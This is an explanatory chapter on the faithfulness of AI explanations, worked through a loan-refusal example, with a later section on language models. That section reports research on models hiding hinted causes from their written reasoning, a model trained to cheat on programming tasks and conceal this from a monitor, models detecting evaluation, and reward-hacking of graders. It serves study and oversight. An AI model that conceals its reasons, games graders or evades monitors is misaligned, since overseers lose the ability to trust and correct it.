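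If all three missed payments are the applicant's own, the same sentence is true but useless as advice, because the applicant can't undo them. The applicant then needs the version with the lower debt ratio. A letter with both counterfactuals helps the applicant contest the refusal and plan a new application. But a letter with only the first would omit that the debt ratio lowered the applicant's score by almost ten points, so counterfactuals are a poor substitute for a list of the main reasons.

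### Where the module sits and what it stores

The explanation module usually runs as a separate service beside the scoring model. For the refusal, the two could work together as follows:

1. The scoring service runs version 4.2.1 on snapshot 7719 of the application and returns 40.
2. The explanation module loads the same snapshot and the same model file, and compares the file's hash with the one in the model registry.
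3. It computes the Shapley values with a fixed sample of 100 other applicants, which takes about 700 runs of the model, and then searches for counterfactuals.
4. It checks that the average and the contributions add up to the logged score: 60 + 5.33 − 9.67 − 15.67 ≈ 40.
5. It stores the results and sends them to the officer's screen and to the program that drafts the letter.

Because the module is separate, a slow explanation does not delay the score, and the lender can replace the explanation method without changing the model. The lender could also generate explanations only on request, which saves computation. But the officer would have to decide without an explanation, and the lender would have to keep the model that produced the score usable for as long as applicants can ask for one.

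The module should store the model version, the reference to the snapshot, the explanation method and its settings, the comparison group and the results. If the method uses random samples, the module should also store the random seed so that an investigator can repeat the calculation exactly. It should also keep the wording that the officer and the applicant saw, because a correct calculation can still be described misleadingly.

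The module must use the model version that the lender used for the decision. Suppose the lender installs version 4.2.2 in December and the applicant asks for an explanation in January. If the new version gives the same application 47, the module would divide up a gap of 13 points instead of 20, and might name the debt ratio as the main reason. That explanation would be correct for the new score, but the lender refused the loan using the old one. The check in step 4 would expose this error. It would miss the error if both versions gave 40 for different reasons, so the module also compares the hashes.

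The module also has to use the inputs and comparison group from the time of the decision. If the credit agency has since deleted two of the missed payments, a module that fetched fresh data would get a score of 52, which would not have led to a refusal. If the average score has since fallen from 60 to 55, a module that used recent applicants for comparison would explain a gap of 15 points instead of the original 20.

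Explanations can also leak information about a model. Someone who collects enough of them may be able to copy the model, a threat ETSI calls model extraction.

Ordinary programming errors can reverse an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer found that when a widely used version of LIME explains a numerical prediction, it stores the results twice, once with the signs reversed. They also found that the obvious way to read the results gives the wrong signs. A lender that made this mistake would tell applicants that missed payments had raised their scores. Selbæk and Hammer now guard against it by running LIME on a simple model whose output is known to rise with one input and checking that the explanation has the right sign. A lender can run the same test before each release, though passing it does not show that the module's explanations of the real model are faithful.

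## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

The lender's explanation module can get every sign right and still name a reason that had little to do with the score of 40. Finding such a mistake requires comparing the explanation with what the model does. Several tests do this, but they rest on different assumptions and sometimes give opposite results.

### Convincing but false

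*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against confusing the two, using the example of a separate program that learns to write explanations from ones written by people.

Suppose the lender trained such a program on thousands of letters by experienced loan officers. For the refused applicant it would probably write "three missed payments", since officers usually give that reason in such cases. The program would have no information about how the model arrived at 40, and the letter would sound just as plausible if the debt ratio had been decisive. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

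An explanation can also be faithful and implausible. Faulty training data might lead a model to lower the score of anyone who earns more than €100,000. An explanation that showed this would seem absurd to a loan officer, but the developer needs to see it. If the lender kept only the explanations that looked sensible, it would throw away the evidence of the fault.

### Scrambling the model's weights

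If a saliency map of an image shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this with several kinds of map in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. They did this in 17 stages for their largest network, which recognises objects in photographs. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

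Plain gradient maps changed when the network was randomized, as they should. So did the maps from GradCAM, which are coarser and drawn from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated gradients, which average the gradients between a blank image and the real one, still showed the outline of a bird, although the pattern of positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original.

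Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. As with Rudin's maps of the husky, an outline in the right place proves little about the model. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

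The test can show that a method is insensitive to the model, but a map that changes may still be wrong. Failing the test is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. In a photo that shows only a bird, a trained network and a random one may both react mainly to the bird's edges.

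### Removing the reasons

A more direct test removes the inputs that the explanation names and runs the model again. If the missed payments were the main reason for the refusal, the score should rise a good deal without them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls the usual measure *comprehensiveness*:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Here x is the application, R is the set of inputs that the explanation names, and s is the model's support for the result. A lower credit score means more support for a refusal, so in the loan case comprehensiveness is how many points the score rises.

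The model cannot score an application with a blank field, so the tester has to fill the field with another value. If the tester uses values from a sample of other applicants, replacing the missed payments raises the score from 40 to 60, and replacing the debt ratio instead raises it to 52. An explanation that names the missed payments therefore gets 20 points, and one that names the debt ratio gets 12.

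Other replacements can reverse this order. Changing three missed payments to two would raise the score by 6 points, and changing the debt ratio from 45% to 32% would raise it by 10, so the debt ratio would look like the better explanation. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that, in removal tests generally, which explanation method comes out best depends heavily on what the tester puts in place of the removed inputs.

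The test also assumes that the model behaves normally on the altered input. A payslip with a black square over the salary resembles nothing in the training data, so the network may be reacting to the square. Testers can retrain the model without the removed inputs, but then they are examining a different model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes the stricter condition that developers must have trained the model for the kind of alteration the test uses. Most credit models now in use would probably not meet this condition.

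Some measures use the sizes of the contributions as well as their order. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends one of these, the *Faithfulness Estimate*, for data in tables. The estimate measures how closely larger contributions correspond to larger changes in the output, on a scale from −1 to 1. The lender's Shapley values would score 0.999, but a high score is easy to get with only three inputs.

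### Two measures, opposite verdicts

Testers can also do the reverse and keep only the inputs that the explanation names. *Sufficiency* measures how much support for the result is lost when they remove the other inputs, so a low value is good. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

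One of their examples, which they use to make a related point, shows how this happens. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, so the total is 9.5. The refusal letter has room for two reasons.

| The letter names | Risk that disappears if both reasons go | Risk that remains if only these reasons stay |
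|---|---|---|
| Late payments and credit inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and high use of credit | 7 | 3 |

Higher is better in both columns. The lender should name the high use of credit if judged by comprehensiveness, but the inquiries if judged by sufficiency. Both calculations are correct, and a more precise measurement would not settle which factor to name.

### Planted causes and similar cases

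Nobody knows the correct explanation for an opaque model's output, so testers sometimes build a case where the correct explanation is known. The pictures with several objects are one example, because a faithful map should highlight the object that determines the label. The lender could train a test model on invented scores that fall by 15 points in certain districts and check whether the module names the district.

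This test assumes that the model has learned the planted rule rather than a substitute, which the tester can check by changing only the district. It also assumes that a module that succeeds on the test model will succeed on the real one, which is much harder to establish. A test model that only adds up points would be too easy to explain, so the planted rule should combine two inputs, as the lender's real model does with debt ratio and missed payments.

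Stability tests compare the explanations of similar cases. A common measure is the largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the input, across slightly altered copies of a case. *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a new explanation method, uses ten samples for each of its stability measures, so it could easily miss a rare large change.

Similar cases don't always deserve similar explanations, although stability tests assume they do. On the lender's readable scorecard, a debt ratio of 40% earns 22 points and one of 41% earns 10, so a faithful explanation has to change sharply between them. A module that cited missed payments in every letter would be perfectly stable, even when they weren't the reason for the decision. Stability is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, but instability is a good reason to look more closely, especially if two runs on the same application give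 different reasons.

Explanations that stay the same after retraining are even harder to get. People with high debts often miss payments too, so two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on the debt ratio and the other on missed payments. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in such cases, no ranking of the inputs by importance can be faithful to each model, stay the same for both, and always place one input above the other. The refused applicant does not need the ranking to stay the same for both models, because only version 4.2.1 made the decision.

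### When two methods disagree

Many practitioners run several explanation methods and check whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

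Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants, which had 20 inputs, than on those of 4,937 criminal defendants, which had seven. They also tended to disagree more when the model was more complex. On news texts, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked image regions almost alike, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods ranked the pixels with almost no correlation (0.001).

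In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, so these people were choosing by plausibility. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two tried to measure faithfulness. The groups were small and the study is four years old, but nothing published since has given practitioners an agreed rule. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

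Two explanations of a model's output can disagree without either being false, since methods such as LIME and Shapley values measure different things. Agreement doesn't prove much either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement as something developers can reduce while training a model, and two methods that agree for that reason could still both be wrong.

### What contributions cannot tell an applicant

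A contribution of −9.67 for the debt ratio seems to imply that a lower debt ratio would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference is unsafe for methods with two properties. First, the contributions must add up to the difference between the output and the average. Second, if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each contribution must depend only on that input's own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

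A simplified case with two models that use only the debt ratio shows why the inference fails. Both models give the applicant, whose ratio is 45%, a score of 40, and both have an average score of 60, so the debt ratio contributes −20 in each. Paying off a little debt raises the applicant's score in one model but lowers it in the other, where higher scores for people with very different debt ratios keep the average at 60. An applicant who knows only the −20 cannot tell which model the lender uses.

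The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The input can vary somewhat around the applicant's value.
- The comparison group includes people outside that range.
- The model is flexible enough to take almost any shape there, as neural networks usually are.

Under these conditions, no rule based on the contributions alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting how the model's output changes near the applicant. The theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every model of that kind, so contributions may still be informative in some cases.

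It does rule out two common uses unless the lender knows more about its model: advising applicants which way to change an input, and concluding from a contribution of zero that the model ignores an input, such as the applicant's district. Contributions are still reliable for linear models, gradients are reliable for very small changes, and Shapley values still describe the gap from the average. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and look at the result, which is how counterfactual explanations work.

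The worst case was fairly typical in experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approval, and compared the contributions with how the networks' outputs changed when the inputs were changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

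A newer test supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's results for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The two correlated only weakly (0.26 to 0.28) on how much a feature mattered, and showed no significant correlation on whether it raised or lowered the output.

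Testing a model directly can require many runs. For a model with ten inputs and an output that changes only gradually, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would find over 90% of the influences they were looking for, without false alarms. The lender has an easier task. Its model has only three inputs, and income is grouped into bands, so the lender could score every possible application.

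### An input that matters and gets zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, criticise Shapley values themselves. They call an input *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees the result, whatever the other inputs are. Shapley values should be zero for irrelevant inputs and nonzero for relevant ones.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a tiny model for which the opposite happens. It has two inputs, A and B, which can each be 0 or 1:

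| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the case to explain) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is, so A is relevant and B is not. The average output is 0.75. Learning A first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1. Learning B first raises it by 0.5, to 1.25, and learning A after that lowers it by 0.25. A's two effects average to 0, which is its Shapley value. B adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

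Huang and Marques-Silva found such failures by searching through functions of three and four yes-or-no inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs, and Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in models with continuous inputs and outputs. SHAP's estimates of Shapley values add further errors. Huang and Marques-Silva found that SHAP ranked the inputs in the same order as the true Shapley values in only 113 of 3,200 cases from six small datasets.

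Defenders can answer that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that such a zero would mislead people whatever the values mean. That goes too far, since B does help explain why this output is above average, as outputs tend to be higher when B is 1. But someone who wants to know what could have changed the result would wrongly look at B.

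It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *The Explanation Game* (2025) explains how to produce such examples deliberately by choosing outputs in parts of the model that have no bearing on the case. Létoffé and colleagues also compared SHAP with their own corrected score on 11 datasets, using a scale from 0 (no overlap between the top-ranked inputs) to 1. The average ranged from 0.0 for images of digits to 0.84 for a small dataset on irises. They see essentially no correlation, which is fair for most of the datasets but not all. The corrected score also assumes their definition of relevance, so a low overlap is evidence against SHAP mainly if one accepts that definition.

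### Choosing the question before the method

The best response to these results is to ask whether a method is faithful for a specific task, rather than in general. A list of contributions can be read as several different claims about the model, and it is true or false only once someone chooses one. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task exactly and then look for a method that solves it. Shanklin and colleagues break the choice into three parts: which altered cases to compare, what counts as a success, and how to combine the results.

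They apply this to a procedure that uses Shapley values to pick the reasons for a refusal notice. The procedure, from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues think the reference applicant should be close to the cut-off, because the notice has to explain why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it. The bank's researchers allow that choice but illustrate their method with a much stronger applicant. By Shanklin and colleagues' reasoning, the lender should compare its applicant with people who scored just over 50, not with the average of 60.

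Combined effects are harder to deal with. In the example with a total risk of 9.5, Shapley values split the joint effect of 4 into 2 for the short credit history and 2 for the high use of credit. A notice with two reasons would therefore name the late payments and the inquiries. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would reduce the risk more than correcting either item in the notice. Ranking inputs by what each would change alone can also fail. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so the notice would name neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open.

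This approach makes explanations testable, but a provider could pick whichever question its module handles best. The lender's auditor or a regulator should therefore help choose the question, as with the pass mark for the loan officers' test. Earlier research cited by Krishna and colleagues showed that an organisation can also build a model whose explanations mislead.

### What an auditor should ask for

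Before relying on the lender's explanations, an auditor should ask the lender to restate them as claims that can be tested by running the model. "Missed payments were the main reason" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that replacing this applicant's payment record with that of people who just passed raises the score more than replacing any other single input. The lender should fix the replacement values in advance, as with the comparison group for Shapley values.

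The auditor should then ask for:

- the results of testing that claim on a random sample of real refusals, with the model version that made them, including the cases in which the claim failed
- the same results with another reasonable set of replacement values
- a test with a planted cause that involves a combination of inputs
- the share of applications for which a repeated run gives a different main reason
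- access to the model, so that the auditor can repeat the tests

Access to the model matters most, and using it need not take much work. Suppose the lender's letters contain sentences such as "With one missed payment instead of three, you would have received the loan." The auditor can draw 300 letters at random, make the stated change in each application and run the model on the results. If every sentence proves true, then very probably fewer than 1% of all the letters contain a false one.

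The auditor needs more judgement to check claims about the main reason. If the missed payments rank first with one set of replacement values and the debt ratio ranks first with another, the auditor should not accept a letter that names only one of them.

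## How can the behaviour of language models be explained?

When a scoring model has three inputs, an auditor can test a claimed reason by changing one input and running the model again. A lender might instead give a language model the whole application file, including bank statements, payslips and a letter from the applicant. The model recommends refusal and adds a fluent paragraph that mentions three missed payments. The paragraph alone doesn't show whether the missed payments affected the recommendation.

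Evidence about why a language model actually gave an answer can come from what the model writes about that answer, from the computation inside the model, or from the documents and training data that influenced the answer.

### Why methods for tables carry over badly

Shapley values for three inputs require the expected scores for eight groups of inputs. If each word is an input, a file of 3,000 words has 2³⁰⁰⁰ such groups, a number with 904 digits. Deleting a single word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. The lender could instead treat each document as one input. Ten documents would make 1,024 groups, which is feasible but takes a lot of computation, and the result would show which document mattered but not which line in it.

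A language model's output is also harder to measure than a score because it is text. To measure a change in a letter, the tester has to choose a number, such as the probability that the model writes "refuse". Most systems also choose their words partly at random, so a file that is refused on one run may be approved on the next. An explanation of one refusal therefore doesn't show how often the model would have refused.

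The lender could try every input to its three-input model, but nobody can do that with a language model. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024), Mock, Schmidt and colleagues consider it practically impossible to describe the possible inputs of such models systematically. Developers instead compare the models on benchmarks, which measure how well a model performs a type of task but don't explain why it refused a particular applicant.

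Unlike a scoring model, a language model can write its own explanations. But like the program trained on loan officers' letters, it can give reasons that are plausible without being faithful, so a lender that uses one may still need an explanation module.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a text that sets out reasoning before the answer. Working in steps often improves the answer, and people can read the reasoning. Researchers test whether the text contains the model's real reasons by giving the model a reason to choose a particular answer, then checking whether that reason appears in the text.

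In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, followed by a new question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and supported whatever answer they had given (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*).

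Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. It works like this:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The researcher asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, for instance that a Stanford professor favours C, or a line that looks like a leaked answer key.
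3. Only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer count, because the hint probably caused the switch.
4. A second language model reads the reasoning in those cases and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

In the loan case, the hint could be a note in the file that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model recommends approval without the note and refusal with it, but its reasoning mentions only the debt ratio, the explanation omits what changed the recommendation.

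| Model | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | Young |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | Young |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | Young |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | Young |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | Young |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | Young |

The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that such percentages are not a fixed property of a model. Young used more explicit hints and a more generous definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The rate also depends on the judge. When Young replaced the single judge with a keyword search backed by three other models, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 74.8% to 94.8%. Comparisons between models are therefore most reliable within one study. In Young's study, model size explained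 almost none of the variation in rates, and two models with 32 billion parameters differed by about 25 percentage points.

The rate at which hints were acknowledged in the reasoning varied widely by type: 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% for an expert's opinion, and only 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. This is a problem for lenders because loan files often contain a colleague's opinion or an earlier decision, which resemble the two hints that were acknowledged less often.

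Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final answers separately. Across the 12 models, about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint in their final answers, although answers to multiple-choice questions may simply be too short to include it. Either way, the applicant sees only the final answer in a refusal letter. The lender may not have the full reasoning either, because some developers show customers only a summary.

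### Incomplete or unfaithful?

A reasoning text can leave out one cause of the answer and still describe others correctly. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the hint experiment wrongly treats such omissions as unfaithfulness. They ran it on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then replaced each of these texts with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, so at least some of the reasoning classified as unfaithful had contributed to the answer.

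Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try again. After 16 attempts, one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. Further attempts hardly helped with hints in hidden data or visual markings. The researchers conclude that some of the omissions come from compressing a complicated process into a short text.

That criticism of the experiment is fair, but it doesn't help an applicant, who receives only one letter. A model that mentions the hint in only 10 of 128 attempts still has a 75% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. An omission can also be as harmful as a falsehood. US lenders may not leave out a principal reason for a refusal, so a letter that omitted the branch manager's note would break this rule even if every sentence in it were true.

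### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, want developers to keep models' written reasoning readable, even though it is incomplete, mainly so that an automated system can check it for signs of misbehaviour. For example, models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in a test.

Their argument starts from the fact that, for each word, information passes through a fixed number of layers in the model. If a calculation needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to continue it in the text by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Sufficiently hard tasks therefore require the model to write out part of its reasoning, usually in ordinary language because that is what it learned from. A model may also write out its reasoning on easier tasks, but it does not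 have to.

Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard for when a chain of thought counts as an explanation. The reasoning must be sound, the answer must depend on the steps, and the text must include every important cause of the answer. Language models compute along many parallel paths, but a chain of thought is a single sequence, so it tends to describe only one of them. Barez and colleagues also had a language model classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety claim depended on the reasoning being faithful. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%.

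The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model's written reasoning is incomplete, and Barez and colleagues accept that it is useful for monitoring. A monitor can detect misconduct if the reasoning contains some trace of it, but an applicant needs to know the reason that decided their case.

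METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has produced the most favourable evidence for monitoring. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR gave models mathematics problems that they could not solve, together with clues to the answers. Some clues were so complicated that a model could use them only by working them out in writing. In 21,272 such runs, METR found three in which a model may have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate detector, which was given the reasoning but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that relied on a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

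METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues often enough, which may have made their reasoning more open than usual. The error rates are also less impressive when misconduct is rare. If 10 of 1,000 loan recommendations depended on something improper, a detector with these rates would catch nearly all 10 but also wrongly flag about 38 of the others.

A more serious problem for the lender is that refusing someone because of a district or a manager's remark doesn't require a long calculation. In this respect it is like METR's simple clues, which were often missing from the reasoning. The detector still recognised about 99% of those, but it only had to detect one known kind of shortcut in mathematics problems, whereas an auditor of loan files would not know in advance what to look for.

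### How training can make the reasoning less readable

Every word of a model's reasoning takes computing time, so developers have an incentive to train models to write less. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning and had another model rate that reasoning for completeness and clarity on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then rewarded reasoning that made the model's own output easier to predict, which recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

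In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a model trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide this from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating at first and 37.4% after the additional training, with false alarms in 3.9% of honest cases. The additional training therefore partly reversed the effect of the earlier training, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. They also point out that reasoning can become more informative either because the model reveals what it was already doing or because it starts doing something else.

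Korbak and colleagues advise developers to report in system cards how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, as OpenAI does at length for GPT-6 Astra. They make no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning. Users who see it could report problems, but developers who publish it might feel pressure to train it to look harmless, which would make it less useful for monitoring. Showing applicants the model's full reasoning could therefore make later reasoning less informative.

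### From activations to an attribution graph

Evidence from inside the model avoids relying on the model's own account. The raw material is the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes between prompt and answer. A single one rarely stands for a single concept, because networks store many concepts as overlapping patterns. In 2025 Anthropic published a method called *circuit tracing*, which separates these patterns into *features* and draws a graph of how the features affect one another and the answer. Researchers build such an *attribution graph* in roughly six steps:

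1. They train substitutes for parts of the network. Each substitute, called a *transcoder*, imitates what its part does with an input but has a much larger set of units, of which only a few are active at a time. These units are the features.
2. They label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. One that responds to "30 days overdue" and "payment not received" might get the label "missed payment".
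3. They run the substitute model on one prompt and hold certain quantities fixed, including the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. Near this prompt, the model then behaves like a set of weighted sums.
4. They calculate the effect of each feature on later features and on the answer.
5. They remove weak features and connections. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output, and the connections that account for 95% of the effect between them.
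6. Experts group related features and interpret what remains. They can check their reading by suppressing a feature in the original model and watching whether the answer changes.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the calculation in step 4 as

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source feature s is, and w(s→t) is the weight of its connection to the target t. If "missed payment" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards the word "refuse", it contributes +1.5. If "high income" has an activity of 2 and a weight of −0.4, it contributes −0.8. The result reads like the lender's scorecard, except that the weights hold only for this file.

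Holding the attention fixed makes the calculation manageable but leaves out part of the explanation. A graph could show that the line about missed payments made a refusal more likely, but not why the model used that line and not the one about the hospital stay.

### An addition that the model describes wrongly

The best-known result concerns how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, Anthropic's graphs showed that the model combined features that calculate with features that work like a lookup table, for example for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and had separately learned a way to add.

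In another case, researchers gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation ending in 4, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

These successes are not yet routine. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only part of what the model did. The prompts were also far shorter than a loan file. Researchers outside Anthropic can now build graphs with open software, but labelling the features is laborious, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a method to reduce that work. A lender that rents a closed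 model cannot build a graph because it has no access to the activations.

### What developers did with such tools in 2026

Anthropic has since developed a faster way to examine activations, described in *Natural language autoencoders*. One model turns an activation into a passage of English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. Anthropic trains the two together and scores them on how closely the rebuilt activation resembles the original. The passages become more informative during training because a vague description gives the second model too little information to rebuild the activation accurately.

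Anthropic uses the method when it tests models before release, partly to find out whether a model detects that it is being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an article about the method, reports that the passages indicated this for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but for less than 1% of conversations with real users. A model may behave better when it detects a test, which would make safety results too favourable.

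The 2026 system cards contain similar findings:

- For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, Anthropic trained an earlier version of the model to describe activations in words. It also identified patterns that correspond to emotions and strengthened them artificially. Strengthening positive emotions led to more destructive actions, as the online notes *White-Box Interpretability* report.
- For Claude Fable 5, released in June, Anthropic examined training episodes on programming tasks where the model could easily have tricked the grader. In about 24% of them, the activations contained signs that the model registered the grading, almost always without a word about it in the text. Digital Applied (2026) gives this figure in a company blog post about the card.

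These tools find things that the written reasoning omits, which makes them valuable for safety testing, but they do not show that what they find caused the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a passage is judged by how well it helps to rebuild the activation, not by whether it identifies what produced the answer. A passage about the loan file might mention the applicant's polite letter because the activation contains that information, even if the letter did not influence the refusal. The descriptions may also be partly invented. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic treated a concept as solid evidence only if it appeared consistently at different places in the text.

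### What a citation proves

Many language-model systems search a collection of documents, add the passages they find to the prompt, and have the model write an answer with citations. A citation can suggest that the source exists, that it says what the answer attributes to it, and that the model relied on it. Readers can check the first two by opening the source. Checking whether the model relied on the source requires removing or changing it and running the model again.

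A language model's citations do not always support its statements. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the answers of four AI search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. In a 2025 study of medical questions, Kevin Wu and colleagues found that the sources cited by GPT-4o with web search did not support about 30% of its individual statements. Developers have since replaced the systems tested in both studies, and today's rates may well be better, so a lender should measure the rate on its own files.

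A model may cite a source it did not rely on, by producing a statement from what it learned in training and then attaching a document that happens to agree. Jonas Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) they found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful in this sense. This may not matter for a question about history, where a reader mainly wants to know whether the statement is true, but for a loan decision it matters whether the cited record determined the outcome.

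A citation would still have been the most useful evidence for an applicant with someone else's missed payments on file. If the letter points to a particular record at the credit agency, the applicant can open it and find the wrong date of birth. An accurate citation would therefore let the applicant discover an error in the record without understanding the model.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

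An answer may also depend on documents that the model saw only in training. To measure the effect of one document exactly, a developer would have to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to repeat for every document. *Influence functions* estimate the effect from the finished model:

influence of z ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(z)

Here z is a training document, p is the probability that the model gives to a text, and ∇ marks the direction in which to change the weights to make that text more likely. H describes how sensitive the training error is to changes in the weights. The influence is large if a change that makes the document more likely also makes the answer more likely. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used further approximations to apply this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

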